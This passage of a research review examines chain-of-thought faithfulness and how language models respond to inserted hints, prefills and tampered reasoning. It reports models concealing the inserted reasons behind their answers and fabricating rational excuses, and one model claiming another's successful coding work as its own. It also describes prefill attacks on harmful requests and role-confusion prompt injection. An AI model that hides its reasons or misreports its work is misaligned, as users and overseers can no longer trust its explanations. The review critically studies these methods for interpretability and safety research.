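A judge may mistake a mention of inserted text for evidence that the text influenced the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* explains that a model can repeat a hint word for word and still rely on its own reasoning, or restate the hint to reject it. The judge in that study had to look for an explicit statement that the hint had influenced the answer. It agreed with human annotators 80% of the time and often missed acknowledgments they had found.

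Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, compared three ways of scoring the same 10,276 traces. In all of them, a model had changed its answer to match a hint in the question. A search for 38 phrase patterns found an acknowledgment in 74.4% of the traces. A second method passed the traces without a match to a panel of three judge models, which raised the rate to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, judging every trace by itself, gave 69.7%. (The phrase-search rates that Young gives for each type of hint average about 82%, so either those or the 74.4% must be wrong.)

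The largest disagreement was over hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people. The search and panel together found an acknowledgment in 97.3% of those traces, while Sonnet found one in 53.9%. Young attributes the gap to different standards, because a phrase such as "the professor suggested" counts as a match whether or not the model relied on the suggestion. The method also changed the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of twelve under the search and panel but seventh under Sonnet.

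Different standards can't explain all of the disagreement. The companion study, *Lie to Me* (2026), reports that the panel and Sonnet had the same prompt, which asked whether the hint was "load-bearing" and not merely mentioned. For hints hidden in the question's metadata, the search and panel found no acknowledgment in 607 traces, but Sonnet found acknowledgments in 297 of them. One possible cause is that the panel saw only 4,000 characters of each trace. Neither study compared the judges with human labels, so we can't tell which was right.

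### Asking the model why

Hao and colleagues tested citation directly. They inserted a thought telling the model to leave an expected item out of a list, then asked about the omission with questions such as "Why didn't you mention Einstein in your list?" Across the 30,000 replies they report, they counted a reply as disclosure only if it gave a reason equivalent to the inserted one and attributed that reason to the model's own decision.

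They also ran a control with a factual reason. They asked for great scientists of the 20th century, inserted a thought about leaving out Newton because he lived centuries earlier, and then asked why Newton was missing. The table shows how often each model disclosed the inserted reason.

| Model | Extreme hint | Plausible hint | Factual reason (control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% | 97.3% |
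| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% | 98.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% | 95.2% |

When the models did not disclose the reason, they often gave another, such as wanting a list that covered diverse fields. Hao and colleagues conclude that models conceal what influenced them. However, disclosure rates differed greatly between requests, which can't be seen from the averages. With plausible hints, Qwen3-235B disclosed the reason in 16 of 100 runs on one request and 99 of 100 on another.

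The judge model saw the hint, the list and the reply, and classified each reply as disclosure, fabrication or evasion. It agreed well with human annotators, matching the majority of three on 93.6% of a sample of 500 replies. But the 6.4% error rate is higher than two of the three disclosure rates for extreme hints, so small differences between those rates are unreliable. The gap between extreme and plausible hints is much too large for such errors to explain.

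Hao and colleagues did not always apply their definition of disclosure strictly. In the Lincoln case study, they count the reply that blamed the user as disclosure, although it leaves out the inserted reason, hatred of humans.

They also tried two other versions of the extreme hint. A milder one ("I don't really like humans") produced disclosure rates of 6.6%, 19.2% and 3.1%, in the same order of models as the table. Another replaced the hatred with a wish to deceive humans and produced rates of 4.7%, 19.6% and 2.8%. The low rates therefore don't depend on angry wording or hate speech. But the second version is a poor test of honesty, because a model that followed a stated wish to deceive people would have a reason to hide it.

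### Runs that had mentioned the item

The paper is inconsistent about which runs were followed by the question. According to the description of the method, it was asked only after runs that left the item out, but the results section reports that it was asked after all 30,000 runs with an inserted hint. The disclosure table is based on 100 replies per request, which also suggests that no runs were excluded.

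If so, the question was sometimes based on a false premise. Going by the published rates, the expected item was still on the list in about 5,300 of the 30,000 runs. A model that had listed Einstein could not truthfully explain leaving him out. Its best reply would be "I did mention him", but the judge had no category for that and would have had to count it as fabrication or evasion.

If every disclosure came from a run that had omitted the item, the disclosure rates for plausible hints would be higher among those runs than among all runs. DeepSeek-R1 omitted the item in 56.4% of runs, so its rate would rise from 35.3% to about 63% (35.3 / 56.4). Qwen3-235B's would rise to about 76% and Qwen3-8B's to about 16%. These are upper limits, but they mean that DeepSeek-R1 could usually disclose a plausible reason after omitting it, whereas the rate across all runs suggests that it usually doesn't.

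The rates for extreme hints would hardly change, reaching at most about 7%, 19% and 1%. In the test of the milder wording, Hao and colleagues asked the question only after omissions, and the rates were similarly low. So the main result for extreme hints holds despite this problem.

The word "mention" is also a problem, because in both of the full conversations that Hao and colleagues publish, DeepSeek-R1 left Einstein out of its top five but named him below the list, once among the "honorable mentions" and once among the "notable omissions". In the first conversation, the model corrected the user on this point before giving its false explanation. A better question would have been "Why isn't Einstein in your top five?"

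### Whether the model could still see the inserted text

Chat software often removes a reasoning model's earlier traces before the next turn to save space. If that happened here, the model's input contained only the request, its own list and the follow-up question, so it could have given the inserted reason only by guessing. A made-up explanation would then reflect missing information, however confident it sounded. If the trace was still there, the model had access to the real reason and did not report it, so concealment is at least possible.

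Hao and colleagues don't state whether they kept the trace, but some replies show that the model could see it in at least some runs. One reply classed as disclosure says the model's private think section contained an "emotionally charged instruction" in "vulgar, irrational terms". In one of the full conversations, the model recalls in its new trace that it excluded Einstein out of "personal resentment toward humanity". The model could hardly have guessed either detail from a polite list of scientists.

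None of the controls shows whether the explanations in the other runs depended on the reasoning trace. A model can explain why Newton is not a 20th-century scientist without seeing any earlier reasoning, so a rate above 95% shows that the judge recognises a correct explanation but not that the model had access to its trace. The researchers also asked models why they had included an item in runs without a hint, and at least 96% of the explanations matched a reason in the original trace, but a model could work out from general knowledge why it had listed Einstein. A simple test would be to ask the same question with the trace kept in one condition and deleted in the other. If deleting the trace made no difference to the explanations, they probably did not depend on it.

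The best evidence of concealment is the conversation in which the model recalled its resentment. It then wrote "I can't reveal that irrational bias", planned a rational-sounding excuse, and gave the user that excuse, so it knew about the inserted reason. In the other conversation, the model never mentions hatred in its new trace and treats the omission as a deliberately provocative choice that it now has to justify.

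In both conversations, the hint called the omission the model's "own decision", and the system prompt called the think section private and hidden from the user. These instructions made secrecy a natural way to continue, although privacy would only require the model to withhold its reason, not to invent another. Hao and colleagues don't report how often such planning occurred. They could estimate a minimum rate of knowing non-disclosure by counting the follow-up traces in which the model recalls the inserted reason and then leaves it out of its reply.

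### Sycophancy in the activations

Hao and colleagues also examined Qwen3-8B's activations while it explained its omissions, comparing them with patterns associated with sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), evil and dishonesty. Researchers find such a pattern by contrasting activations from responses that show a trait with activations from responses that don't.

With extreme hints, the highest correlation for any requested item was 0.56 for sycophancy, 0.44 for evil and 0.41 for dishonesty. These maximums don't show how strong the correlation was in a typical run. Dishonesty had the weakest correlation, which is odd if the explanations were lies.

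A later analysis scored the model's activations on the sycophancy pattern for three groups of replies: those after runs without a hint, those that disclosed an extreme hint and those that did not disclose one. Averaged over the whole reply, the scores were 0.207, 0.291 and 0.370 respectively. At the last token before the reply, they were −0.260, −0.291 and 0.250. The researchers argue that a general habit of being agreeable when asked follow-up questions can't explain this, because the non-disclosing runs already differed before the model began its explanation.

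The difference isn't evidence of an intention to deceive. The activations at that token reflect everything earlier in the conversation, including the model's list and perhaps its trace, so they may differ because the conversations differed. The comparison group is also small, since Qwen3-8B disclosed extreme hints in 1.0% of runs, or about 50 replies. The published scores have no error estimates. The researchers made this comparison only for sycophancy, not for dishonesty. They also didn't change the activations to see whether disclosure changed, so the pattern may accompany the false explanations without causing them.

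A model can also give a false explanation without having a true one to hide. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) edited models' activations instead of their text. For example, while a model processed a request for a haiku about a cellphone, Ou added an activation pattern taken from the same model as it prepared to write about a quark. In runs without a warning, four models wrote about the substituted topic in 95 of 96 haikus.

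Ou then added warnings to the prompt, some of which named the true topic. The models still seldom wrote about that topic alone. One 7-billion-parameter model made up a story about the user in 29% of its warned traces, for example that the user had asked for one topic and then corrected it to the other. The share was 46% when the warning named the true topic.

This is confabulation, a fluent explanation of one's behaviour that does not give the actual cause. Nothing in the text described the edit, so the model had no written cause to report or conceal. With inserted text, by contrast, the model may be able to read the cause. Still, Ou's results show that an invented excuse does not by itself establish deception, even when it becomes more elaborate under questioning.

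### Whether people can see what a step depends on

If a model's explanation is unreliable, a researcher might instead read the trace and judge which sentences mattered. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested how well people can do this. They took 30 traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote on school word problems. For each target sentence, they deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model generate the target again, always picking the most probable token so that random sampling could not cause a change. If the new sentence clearly differed in meaning, they counted the target as dependent on the deleted sentence.

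Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree then answered 50 questions each. They saw the trace up to the target and chose which of four earlier sentences the target depended on. They also saw how the target would begin if that sentence were missing. Their average accuracy was 29.0%, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Neither taking longer over a question nor having a technical background helped.

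Even when at least half of the people chose the same sentence, which happened on 25 questions, they were right only 40% of the time. (The abstract gives 42%, which is impossible with 25 questions.) People's accuracy was 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen's, which is worse than chance.

Some of these errors reflect how the researchers defined dependence. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep and Charleston has four times as many. The target sentence multiplies 4 by 20. Most people chose an earlier sentence stating that Charleston has four times as many, but the measured answer was the sentence giving Seattle's 20 sheep. The calculation does need the "four times" fact, but that fact appeared again just before the target, so deleting the sentence people chose made little difference.

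In another problem, the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on "let me break this down step by step". Without that remark, the model began to plan its next step instead of restating the distance. The remark affected what the model wrote next, but few readers would call it a reason why the distance is 60 meters.

So the study shows that reading a trace is a poor way to predict what will change when a sentence is removed, which is what a researcher needs to know when asking whether a model used inserted text. It doesn't show that people misunderstand the logic of a trace in 71% of cases. A judge model has to make much the same prediction when deciding whether an answer depended on a hint. Levy and colleagues did not test judge models on this, and there is little reason to trust such models without a test.

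### Mention without use, and use without mention

A model may mention an inserted sentence later without having used it, because it could have reached the same sentence another way. If a researcher inserts "Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle" into a trace on the sheep problem, the model will probably repeat the fact later. But it would have taken that fact from the question anyway, so the repetition doesn't show that it used the insertion. Whole steps can also be redundant. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) reports that many steps in mathematical reasoning contribute very little to the answer, and calls them decorative. The measure is approximate and can miss some of the ways a step matters, so "decorative" means only that the researchers found little effect.

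Inserted text can also change which words a model is likely to write next without the model ever describing that change. Qwen3-8B, for example, usually obeyed the extreme hints but almost never cited them. The model only had to continue from the hint to produce the list. When the user later asked why Einstein was missing, it could write a plausible reply about the diversity of fields, because people often give such reasons for lists like this.

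## Whether models recognise inserted text as foreign

Detection means that a model correctly reports that someone else supplied or altered text in its turn. Detection doesn't settle whether the model has adopted that text. People often adopt arguments they know came from someone else, and they disown slips of the tongue that they did make. Similarly, a model can report that the argument for blockbuster games was inserted and still reason from it. It can also show resistance, returning to its usual answer, without ever identifying the argument as foreign.

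### Measuring detection and resistance separately

Wang and colleagues measured both in the experiment the indie-games example came from. Besides altering the trace, they inserted text in two other places. Sometimes they wrote roughly the first 25 words of the visible answer, stopping mid-sentence. At other times they invented a complete earlier reply that chose blockbusters and added a user message after it asking for one final answer.

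In the main experiment, the tested model had written the inserted text itself, in a separate run where the researchers told it which option to support. "Foreign" therefore means that the tested model did not produce the words at that point in the conversation, even if it wrote them elsewhere.

Claude Opus 4.5 chose consistently on 652 of the questions. For each of these, the researchers inserted text arguing against the model's usual choice (opposite-direction) and, in separate runs, text arguing for it (same-direction).

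A judge model recorded resistance when the final position did not match the inserted text, and it counted hedged answers as resistance too. To measure detection, the researchers waited until the model had replied and then told it that someone might have tampered with its earlier content. The model had to answer "me" or "not me" immediately, without reasoning. They scored the answers by balanced accuracy:

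balanced accuracy = ½ [P("not me" | inserted text) + P("me" | no inserted text)]

Opus 4.5 scored 67.6% balanced accuracy on opposite-direction traces, where guessing or always giving the same answer scores 50%. This measure averages the share of altered traces detected and the share of untampered replies left unflagged. Opus 4.5 never flagged an untampered reply, so it detected about 35% of the altered traces. It resisted 48.6% of the altered traces. (The paper's appendices give 67.2% and 72% for what appears to be the same balanced accuracy, so the exact figure is uncertain.) The model detected altered answers at about the same rate, but only 9% of invented earlier replies.

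Four of the eight models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3) almost never detected the insertions, but they still resisted some of them.

### Four combinations

Detection and resistance can combine in four ways. The table illustrates each combination with the indie-games example and gives its share of Opus 4.5's runs with opposite-direction traces. Wang and colleagues report the 25% and 11% figures, and the other two follow from the totals.

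| Detects | Resists | In the example | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Chooses indie games, then says "not me" | about 24% |
| No | Yes | Chooses indie games, then says "me" | 25% |
| Yes | No | Chooses blockbusters, then says "not me" | 11% |
| No | No | Chooses blockbusters, then says "me" | about 40% |

Resistance to inserted text doesn't show that a model treats the text as foreign. The paper prints three of the model's replies to the indie-games question, one for each kind of insertion. All three end with indie games, but the paper doesn't give the model's answers to the detection question for them. In the altered trace, the model continued the praise of motion capture, then wrote that some of its "most memorable gaming moments" came from smaller titles, and changed sides. If it had then answered "me" to the detection question, it would have weighed and rejected the inserted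 argument as it might reject one of its own.

A model that chooses blockbusters and then says "not me" has followed text that it can identify as inserted. The argument may have persuaded it, but it may also have been awkward to finish with indie games after half a sentence of praise for blockbusters. When the researchers had begun its visible answer, Opus 4.5 detected the insertion without resisting it in 28% of runs and resisted without detecting it in only 12%. When they invented an earlier reply instead, so that the model could start a new turn, it detected without resisting in 4% of runs and resisted without detecting in 28%.

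Across all models, kinds of insertion and directions, the correlation between balanced accuracy and resistance was only 0.08. That figure compares average rates, and half the models almost never detected the insertions, so detection and resistance could still be related in individual runs. In the table, Opus 4.5 resisted in about two-thirds of the runs in which it detected the altered trace, but in fewer than 40% of the others.

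Resistance may even cause detection, because a model that resists leaves a visible contradiction in its own turn, and the detection question came after the reply. In one run, the trace leaned towards saltwater but Opus 4.5 answered freshwater, then cited the mismatch as its reason for suspecting tampering. It mentioned such a contradiction in about half of its explanations for flagging an invented earlier reply.

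### Style and preference

Wang and colleagues had four other models reword the inserted text in their own styles without changing its arguments. They then estimated how much the new style and the direction of the argument affected the odds of detection and resistance.

Rewording multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 for Claude Opus 4.5, which would raise a 20% chance to about 54%. It multiplied the odds by 5.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. An argument against the model's preference had a smaller effect, multiplying the odds by 1.7 to 1.8 for these three models, and the effect was not statistically significant for Haiku. The finding that style drives detection therefore applies to the Claude models but not to Google's Gemini 3 Flash, for which rewording made no difference and an argument against the model's preference multiplied the odds by 3.7.

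In all eight models, resistance depended mainly on whether the inserted argument opposed the model's preference. Opposing arguments multiplied the odds of resistance by between 6.5 and 32.4, while rewording had little consistent effect. The design partly explains this result. To resist an argument that supported its preference, a model had to abandon a choice it had made in all seven wordings of the question, so such resistance was bound to be rare.

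A further test avoids this problem by using only inserted text that argues against the model's usual choice, and by including questions on which Opus 4.5 had been less consistent. The more often Opus 4.5 had made the same choice in the seven ordinary runs, the more it resisted an argument for the other side, but its detection rate hardly changed. A strong prior preference therefore helps the model keep its answer without helping it recognise inserted text.

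Better imitation made inserted text harder to detect. When the model writing the inserted text first saw five of its own ordinary replies, Opus 4.5's detection rate fell from 34% to 6% for altered traces, and to zero for the other two kinds of insertion. Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 89% to 4% for altered traces. Resistance also fell, but by less.

At the other extreme, the researchers inserted text rewritten in pirate dialect. Opus 4.5 flagged it 93% of the time, but DeepSeek V3 never did in 2,076 attempts. Gemma 3 27B flagged only 1% of text in shouted capitals but 96% of text in a babyish internet style. Some low scores in the main experiment may therefore mean only that the inserted text was too similar to the model's own.

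The two measures diverged most clearly on 331 questions about ethics and the model's own values, such as whether gaining power is its highest priority. With altered traces, Opus 4.5's resistance rose to 86.8%, while its balanced accuracy fell to 52.7%, close to guessing. When it objected openly, it criticised the question or called the inserted text its own mistake. In one case, the invented earlier reply claimed that it was wrong to wake a niece for school. The model reversed this but took responsibility for the reply, adding, "My first response was overthinking it to an absurd degree."

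### Edits to native reasoning traces

Napa and colleagues, of Johns Hopkins University, edited the native traces of open-weight models, whereas the altered traces in those Claude runs were in the visible reply. They modified half of the traces and warned the models that this might have happened. The models judged whether a trace had been modified either after it was complete or while they were still reasoning.

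Accuracy was generally only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing, and often not significantly. Most models could not reliably tell that the second half of their reasoning was missing on two of the three question sets. Replacing the entire trace with another model's was about as hard to detect. When the models were still reasoning, accuracy was usually no better, and sometimes below 50%. In early runs without a warning, accuracy was at chance, and the researchers dropped that condition.

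To test for self-recognition, Napa and colleagues also gave each model traces that a different model had written on the same problems, modified half of them, and asked the same question. A model that knew its own style of reasoning should have found changes to its own traces easier to detect. No model did significantly better with its own traces, and two did slightly better with other models' traces. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models were noticing oddities in reasoning generally. But with 200 questions, the size of one of their sets, a difference of less than about 10 percentage points would usually not reach significance, so a small advantage could have gone unnoticed.

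They then told the models that someone had changed one step, and how, and asked which step it was. When the change was an inserted irrelevant step, accuracy ranged from 42.5% (GPT-OSS-120B) to 89.5% (Qwen3-235B). When a step had been deleted or reworded, accuracy was in the low single digits. In a variation of the test, the inserted step was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from what came before, and accuracy dropped well below chance. The argument about voice acting is relevant to a choice between kinds of game, so these models would probably not detect it either, and we couldn't tell from their failure to flag it whether they had adopted it.

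An informal earlier study, which Napa and colleagues set out to extend, tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on mathematics problems. As an easy control, the researchers replaced one sentence of the reasoning trace with "I'm a pirate!" DeepSeek-R1 reported tampering in 42.2% of these runs and GPT-OSS-120B in 1.4%. In one trace, DeepSeek-R1 questioned in writing whether the sentence was its own, wrote that this might be the modification, and then resumed a problem about seating eight people around a table. When the replacement was only a paraphrase, both models identified it about as often as they would have by picking a sentence at random.

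Surprisingly, GPT-OSS-120B almost never reported the pirate sentence in the earlier study but found 42.5% of the irrelevant steps in the later one. The tasks and instructions differed. The earlier researchers struggled to write a prompt that got GPT-OSS-120B to recognise that a user could modify its reasoning, whereas Napa and colleagues told it that a step had been inserted. A model that doesn't recognise that tampering is possible has to explain the pirate sentence some other way or ignore it. The earlier study also found that models were more likely to flag edits that contradicted their instructions, including safety reminders inserted into the reasoning of a model told to be harmful.

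### A word the model did not choose

An experiment at Anthropic gives some evidence that detection can also depend on a model's earlier activations, not only on oddities in the text. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked which word came to mind. He prefilled the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked the model if it had meant to say that or if it was an accident. The model usually said it was an accident.

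For the main test, Lindsey made an activation pattern to represent "bread" by recording the model's activations as it was about to answer "Tell me about bread" and subtracting its average activations for other words. He then added this pattern while the model was reading the original sentence, before the prefilled word. The visible conversation stayed the same, but the model became less likely to call the word an accident. In the "bread" example, it made up a reason why the word had come to mind, then backed away from that explanation because it was so strange.

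Lindsey repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words, and used two controls. Adding the pattern for a different word did not have the same effect, so a disturbance alone doesn't explain the result. Adding the matching pattern after the prefilled word, while the model was reading the follow-up question, didn't have the same effect either, so the concept had to be present before the word appeared.

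Lindsey concludes that the model uses a record of what it had intended to say. Activations at earlier tokens can indicate which word the model was likely to produce next. If the reply contains a different word, the mismatch gives the model some evidence that it didn't generate that word.

However, the added pattern may work more like extra context than an intention. If the model processes the sentence as though it had something to do with bread, "bread" becomes a reasonable reply, and the model may accept it for that reason. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence correctly, so the pattern had not overwritten the text, but it may still have changed what the model took the sentence to be about.

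The effect was strongest in Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, the most capable models tested, and Lindsey describes such abilities as highly unreliable. The experiment also used single words, such as "bread", which a model could hardly adopt in any demanding sense because saying it meant to write one commits it to very little. Still, the experiment shows that a researcher can make a model claim text as its own without changing the text.

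### An accident or tampering

"Accident" is also an odd description of a word that someone else supplied. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) tested ten open-weight models on 1,085 harmful requests, and began the models' replies with text that made them more likely to comply. They then asked either Lindsey's question, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?", or one about outside interference, "Did anyone tamper with your response?"

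On requests where the prefill had changed whether the model refused, the models said they had meant the reply in 25.3% of cases on average. That figure needs a comparison, because some models claim or disown nearly everything. The researchers therefore subtract this rate from the same rate for ordinary replies:

recognition gap = P(claims reply | no prefill) − P(claims reply | prefill)

Qwen3-14B had the largest gap between the shares of ordinary and prefilled replies it claimed as its own, at 74.1 percentage points. It claimed 12.7% of its prefilled replies and, by subtraction, about 87% of its ordinary ones. The smallest models had little or no gap, and some had a negative one. Qwen3-4B made little distinction between prefilled and ordinary replies, so its low claim rate for harmful replies, 5.5%, is not evidence of good recognition.

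On the question about tampering, however, the three larger Qwen models, including Qwen3-14B, almost always denied it with or without a prefill, so their gap was zero. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B had gaps of 24.1 and 26.6 points. Qwen3-14B therefore usually said both that it hadn't meant a prefilled reply and that nobody had interfered with it. These answers are consistent if the model treats the reply as its own mistake, as Opus 4.5 did with the reply about the niece. But an answer counts as detection here only if it reports interference.

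The first question may mostly measure disapproval. When the models disowned a reply, they usually cited safety or rules about refusing. When Nguyen and colleagues edited some models' parameters to remove an activation pattern associated with refusal, the gap on the first question fell to nearly zero. Removing a random pattern also reduced the gap in most cases, so refusal may not be the only factor. They also trained models to answer the first question correctly, but this did not improve the models' answers to the question about tampering. A general ability to recognise their own replies should have helped the models with both.

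The trivial questions in the indie-games experiment largely avoid this problem, although the reports people most want from a model concern serious subjects.

### Clues that have nothing to do with authorship

A model can also give the right answer about authorship for an irrelevant reason. Wang and colleagues reloaded saved conversations written by GPT-5.2 and asked Opus 4.5 whether the earlier messages were its own. Their software had added a tag containing an encoded message identifier to the end of each reply. People viewing the transcripts could not see the tags, but the model could, and it sometimes cited them as evidence that the messages weren't its own. Removing the tags changed its attribution rate by 24 percentage points on chat transcripts. On coding transcripts, the change was smaller and in the opposite direction.

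Some models, notably Gemini and GPT-5.2, were also more likely to claim coding work when it had succeeded. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro saw Claude Sonnet 4.5 fix a software bug and pass the tests, then claimed the work as its own, saying "I remember the whole thinking process," although the reasoning was Claude's. Recognition tests that insert failed work may therefore find high detection rates mainly because models are less likely to claim work that failed.

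Some models simply favour one answer. Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" for almost all coding transcripts, including most of its own successful ones. Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88% of transcripts in which an AI agent did something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research. But the researchers had no comparable transcripts that Opus 4.5 had written itself, so they couldn't measure how often it would wrongly answer "not me" about its own misconduct.

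Detection also depends on how the model is asked. When Opus 4.5 could reason before answering, its balanced accuracy on opposite-direction traces rose from 72% to 96%. Accuracy fell when the question didn't mention tampering. In another test, a system prompt warning that someone might have inserted text raised detection by 24 to 28 percentage points and resistance by 17 to 45. With invented earlier replies, however, the warning also made the model depart from untampered text in 12% of runs instead of 1%. A warning can therefore change the behaviour the researcher is trying to observe.

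Warning a model about tampering can lead it to report tampering when its confusion comes from the task itself. In the study with the pirate sentence, DeepSeek-R1 wrongly reported tampering in 0.1% of ordinary runs on a set of marketing questions. When the prompt also gave it a reason to answer incorrectly, the rate rose to 20%, although nobody had touched the trace. The model often got confused about which wrong answer to choose and mistook this for interference.

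Models rarely mention tampering unless the prompt hints at it. Wang and colleagues replaced one assistant message in each of a set of existing conversations and tested 14 models on them. When asked to rate how likely a message was to have been replaced, Opus 4.6 rated a replaced message higher than an original one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When asked only to continue the conversation, every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of replies. Claude Sonnet 4 answered with certainty that a message about a programming tool did not belong in a conversation about a Holocaust denier, but it continued the same conversation without commenting on the message.

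Even the ratings in that test do not show self-recognition, because the tested models had not written the original messages either. The models only had to notice that one message differed from the others. For instance, in one conversation a long list of official sources on crime followed several short, casual replies.

Finally, the simulated thinking block may itself look suspicious, whatever argument it contains. When Opus 4.5 explained why it had flagged an altered trace, it cited an unusual structure 97% of the time, mainly the visible thinking tag, which it seldom writes in reply to casual questions. But the published examples of its untampered replies contain the same tag, and it flagged none of the untampered replies in the main test. If all of those replies had the tag, the tag alone can't explain the 67.6%. The model also gave these explanations in runs where it could reason before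 answering, so they may not give the real basis of its immediate verdicts.

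## What internal representations show

The measures so far depend on what a model writes. With an open-weight model, researchers can also examine activations to ask who the model represents as speaking, what it represents as true, and which internal states change the outcome. Probes help with the first two questions, but the third requires intervening on those states.

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers. Its activations for a token at one layer form a list of numbers called a hidden state, which the next layer updates. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The weights define a direction in the space of possible hidden states, and the further a state lies along that direction, the higher the probability.

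### Who is speaking

A probe trained on ordinary conversations couldn't settle whether a model represents the inserted argument for blockbuster games as its own reasoning. In those conversations, text inside thinking tags sounds like reasoning and text inside user tags sounds like a user, so the probe could learn the style, the tags or both.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, avoided this problem by putting identical text under different tags. For each model, they placed 250 passages of ordinary web text in system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool tags, so that every passage appeared in all five roles. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the role from the hidden states of the words inside the tags. Since the words were the same in every role, the classifier could only distinguish the roles by the effect of the tags. They also added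 random filler text to keep the classifier from relying on position, because a model's answer normally comes after its reasoning.

Their score for reasoning, which they call "CoTness", is

CoTness(t) = P(reasoning role | hₜ),

where hₜ is the hidden state at token t. They interpret it as the probability that the model represents the token as its own reasoning.

One test of the classifier used a short conversation about growing tomatoes, in which gpt-oss-20b had reasoned before each reply. With the correct tags, the reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, while the user's words and the model's replies averaged 3% and 5%. Without tags, the reasoning still averaged 83% (the appendix gives 82%). With the whole conversation inside user tags, the reasoning averaged 85% CoTness and scored only 2% for the user role.

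This is surprising because the classifier had learned only the effect of tags. A reasoning style must therefore move the hidden states in much the same direction as a thinking tag does, and in this conversation the style had a stronger effect than the user tags.

These three figures come from one conversation with one model. In a larger check with 200 conversations and four models, the researchers moved users' messages and assistants' replies into tool tags, which normally mark outside data such as web pages. The check did not cover reasoning. The table shows the average scores for the users' messages.

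| Model | User score in user tags | User score in tool tags | Tool score in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Ye and colleagues are mainly interested in security, and they report that text imitating a trusted role can lead models to ignore their safety rules.

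A high CoTness score doesn't show that a model takes the words to be its own. In a larger set of conversations with gpt-oss-20b, reasoning-style text written by another model averaged 79%, compared with 68% for gpt-oss-20b's own reasoning. The classifier had learned to distinguish reasoning from other roles, but not to distinguish one model's reasoning from another's. It is therefore safer to interpret a high score as meaning that the text sounds like reasoning to the model than that the model recognizes the reasoning as its own. This interpretation would also fit Napa and colleagues' finding that models were no better at detecting changes in their own traces than in other models'.

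Ye and colleagues also conclude that the model has no separate representations for text with a thinking tag and text that merely sounds like reasoning. Their results don't establish this, because the model could record the tag along a direction that the classifier doesn't use. Only the tag differed between roles in the training text, so training didn't penalize the classifier for using a direction that also responds to style. A better test would put reasoning-style, user-style and neutral text under every tag, then train one classifier to predict the tag and another to predict the style.

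The behaviour of other models suggests that some record of the tags survives in their activations. In the Lincoln example, moving the first-person hint from the trace to the user's message changed whose decision DeepSeek-R1 said it was. Tsui's models corrected errors in a user's message that they left uncorrected in their own turn. They could hardly have done so if their activations did not distinguish the two positions.

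Position within the text can also affect the scores. Ye and colleagues found that the score for the system role fell steadily as the text went on, and that inserting system tags made no difference. A researcher who probes an inserted thought should therefore compare it with other text at the same position in the trace.

### What the model represents as true

A probe for truth seems closer to measuring what adoption requires. If a researcher inserts a false claim and the model comes to represent it as true, the model seems to have done more than copy it. But Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that the meaning of such a probe's reading can change during a conversation.

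They worked mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes-or-no questions with known answers, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and gave the model each question twice, once with "Yes" already in its turn and once with "No". They trained a probe on the hidden state at that word to separate factual answers from non-factual ones. Their summary measure is the margin

M = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)],

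which adds up the differences over all questions q. Here φ is the probe's score before its conversion into a probability, a⁺ is the factual answer and a⁻ the non-factual one. M is negative when the non-factual answers score higher overall.

The researchers began with a game in which a user declares that it is opposite day and the model's turns then contain wrong answers, such as that the Earth is larger than the sun. After three such exchanges, the margin for other science questions had turned negative. The probe might have learned only which answer the conversation called for, so the researchers trained a new probe on questions both with and without the game. In both cases, they labelled the answers by whether they were factually correct.

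The new probe's scores could still reverse. The researchers replayed two scripts that Gemma had not written, as though the conversations had really happened. One was a published conversation about whether a chatbot is conscious. In the other, a chatbot promotes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin stayed clearly positive for general science questions but turned negative for questions about each conversation's topic.

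The model's answers changed too. After the chakra script, its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to 0%, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%. This case is clearer than the one about machine consciousness, where people dispute the right answers.

When the researchers held a similar conversation about consciousness with Gemma itself, the margin reversed in much the same way. So a truth probe's reading can change because of words the model never produced. Macar and colleagues found that off-policy text had little effect, but they inserted single sentences, whereas these scripts ran for several turns.

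The reversal depended heavily on whether the model was speaking as the character. In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the margin rose and fell as the speaker changed. The margin changed much less after science-fiction stories that the model had supposedly written at a user's request, even one in which a language model with the same name becomes conscious.

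A truth probe may therefore track what the current character believes. When answering ordinary questions, the character is a knowledgeable assistant, so its beliefs match the facts. In a game of opposite day, the character presumably still knows the right answers and reverses them. A direction that tracked the character's beliefs would pass both tests but reverse when the character believed in chakras.

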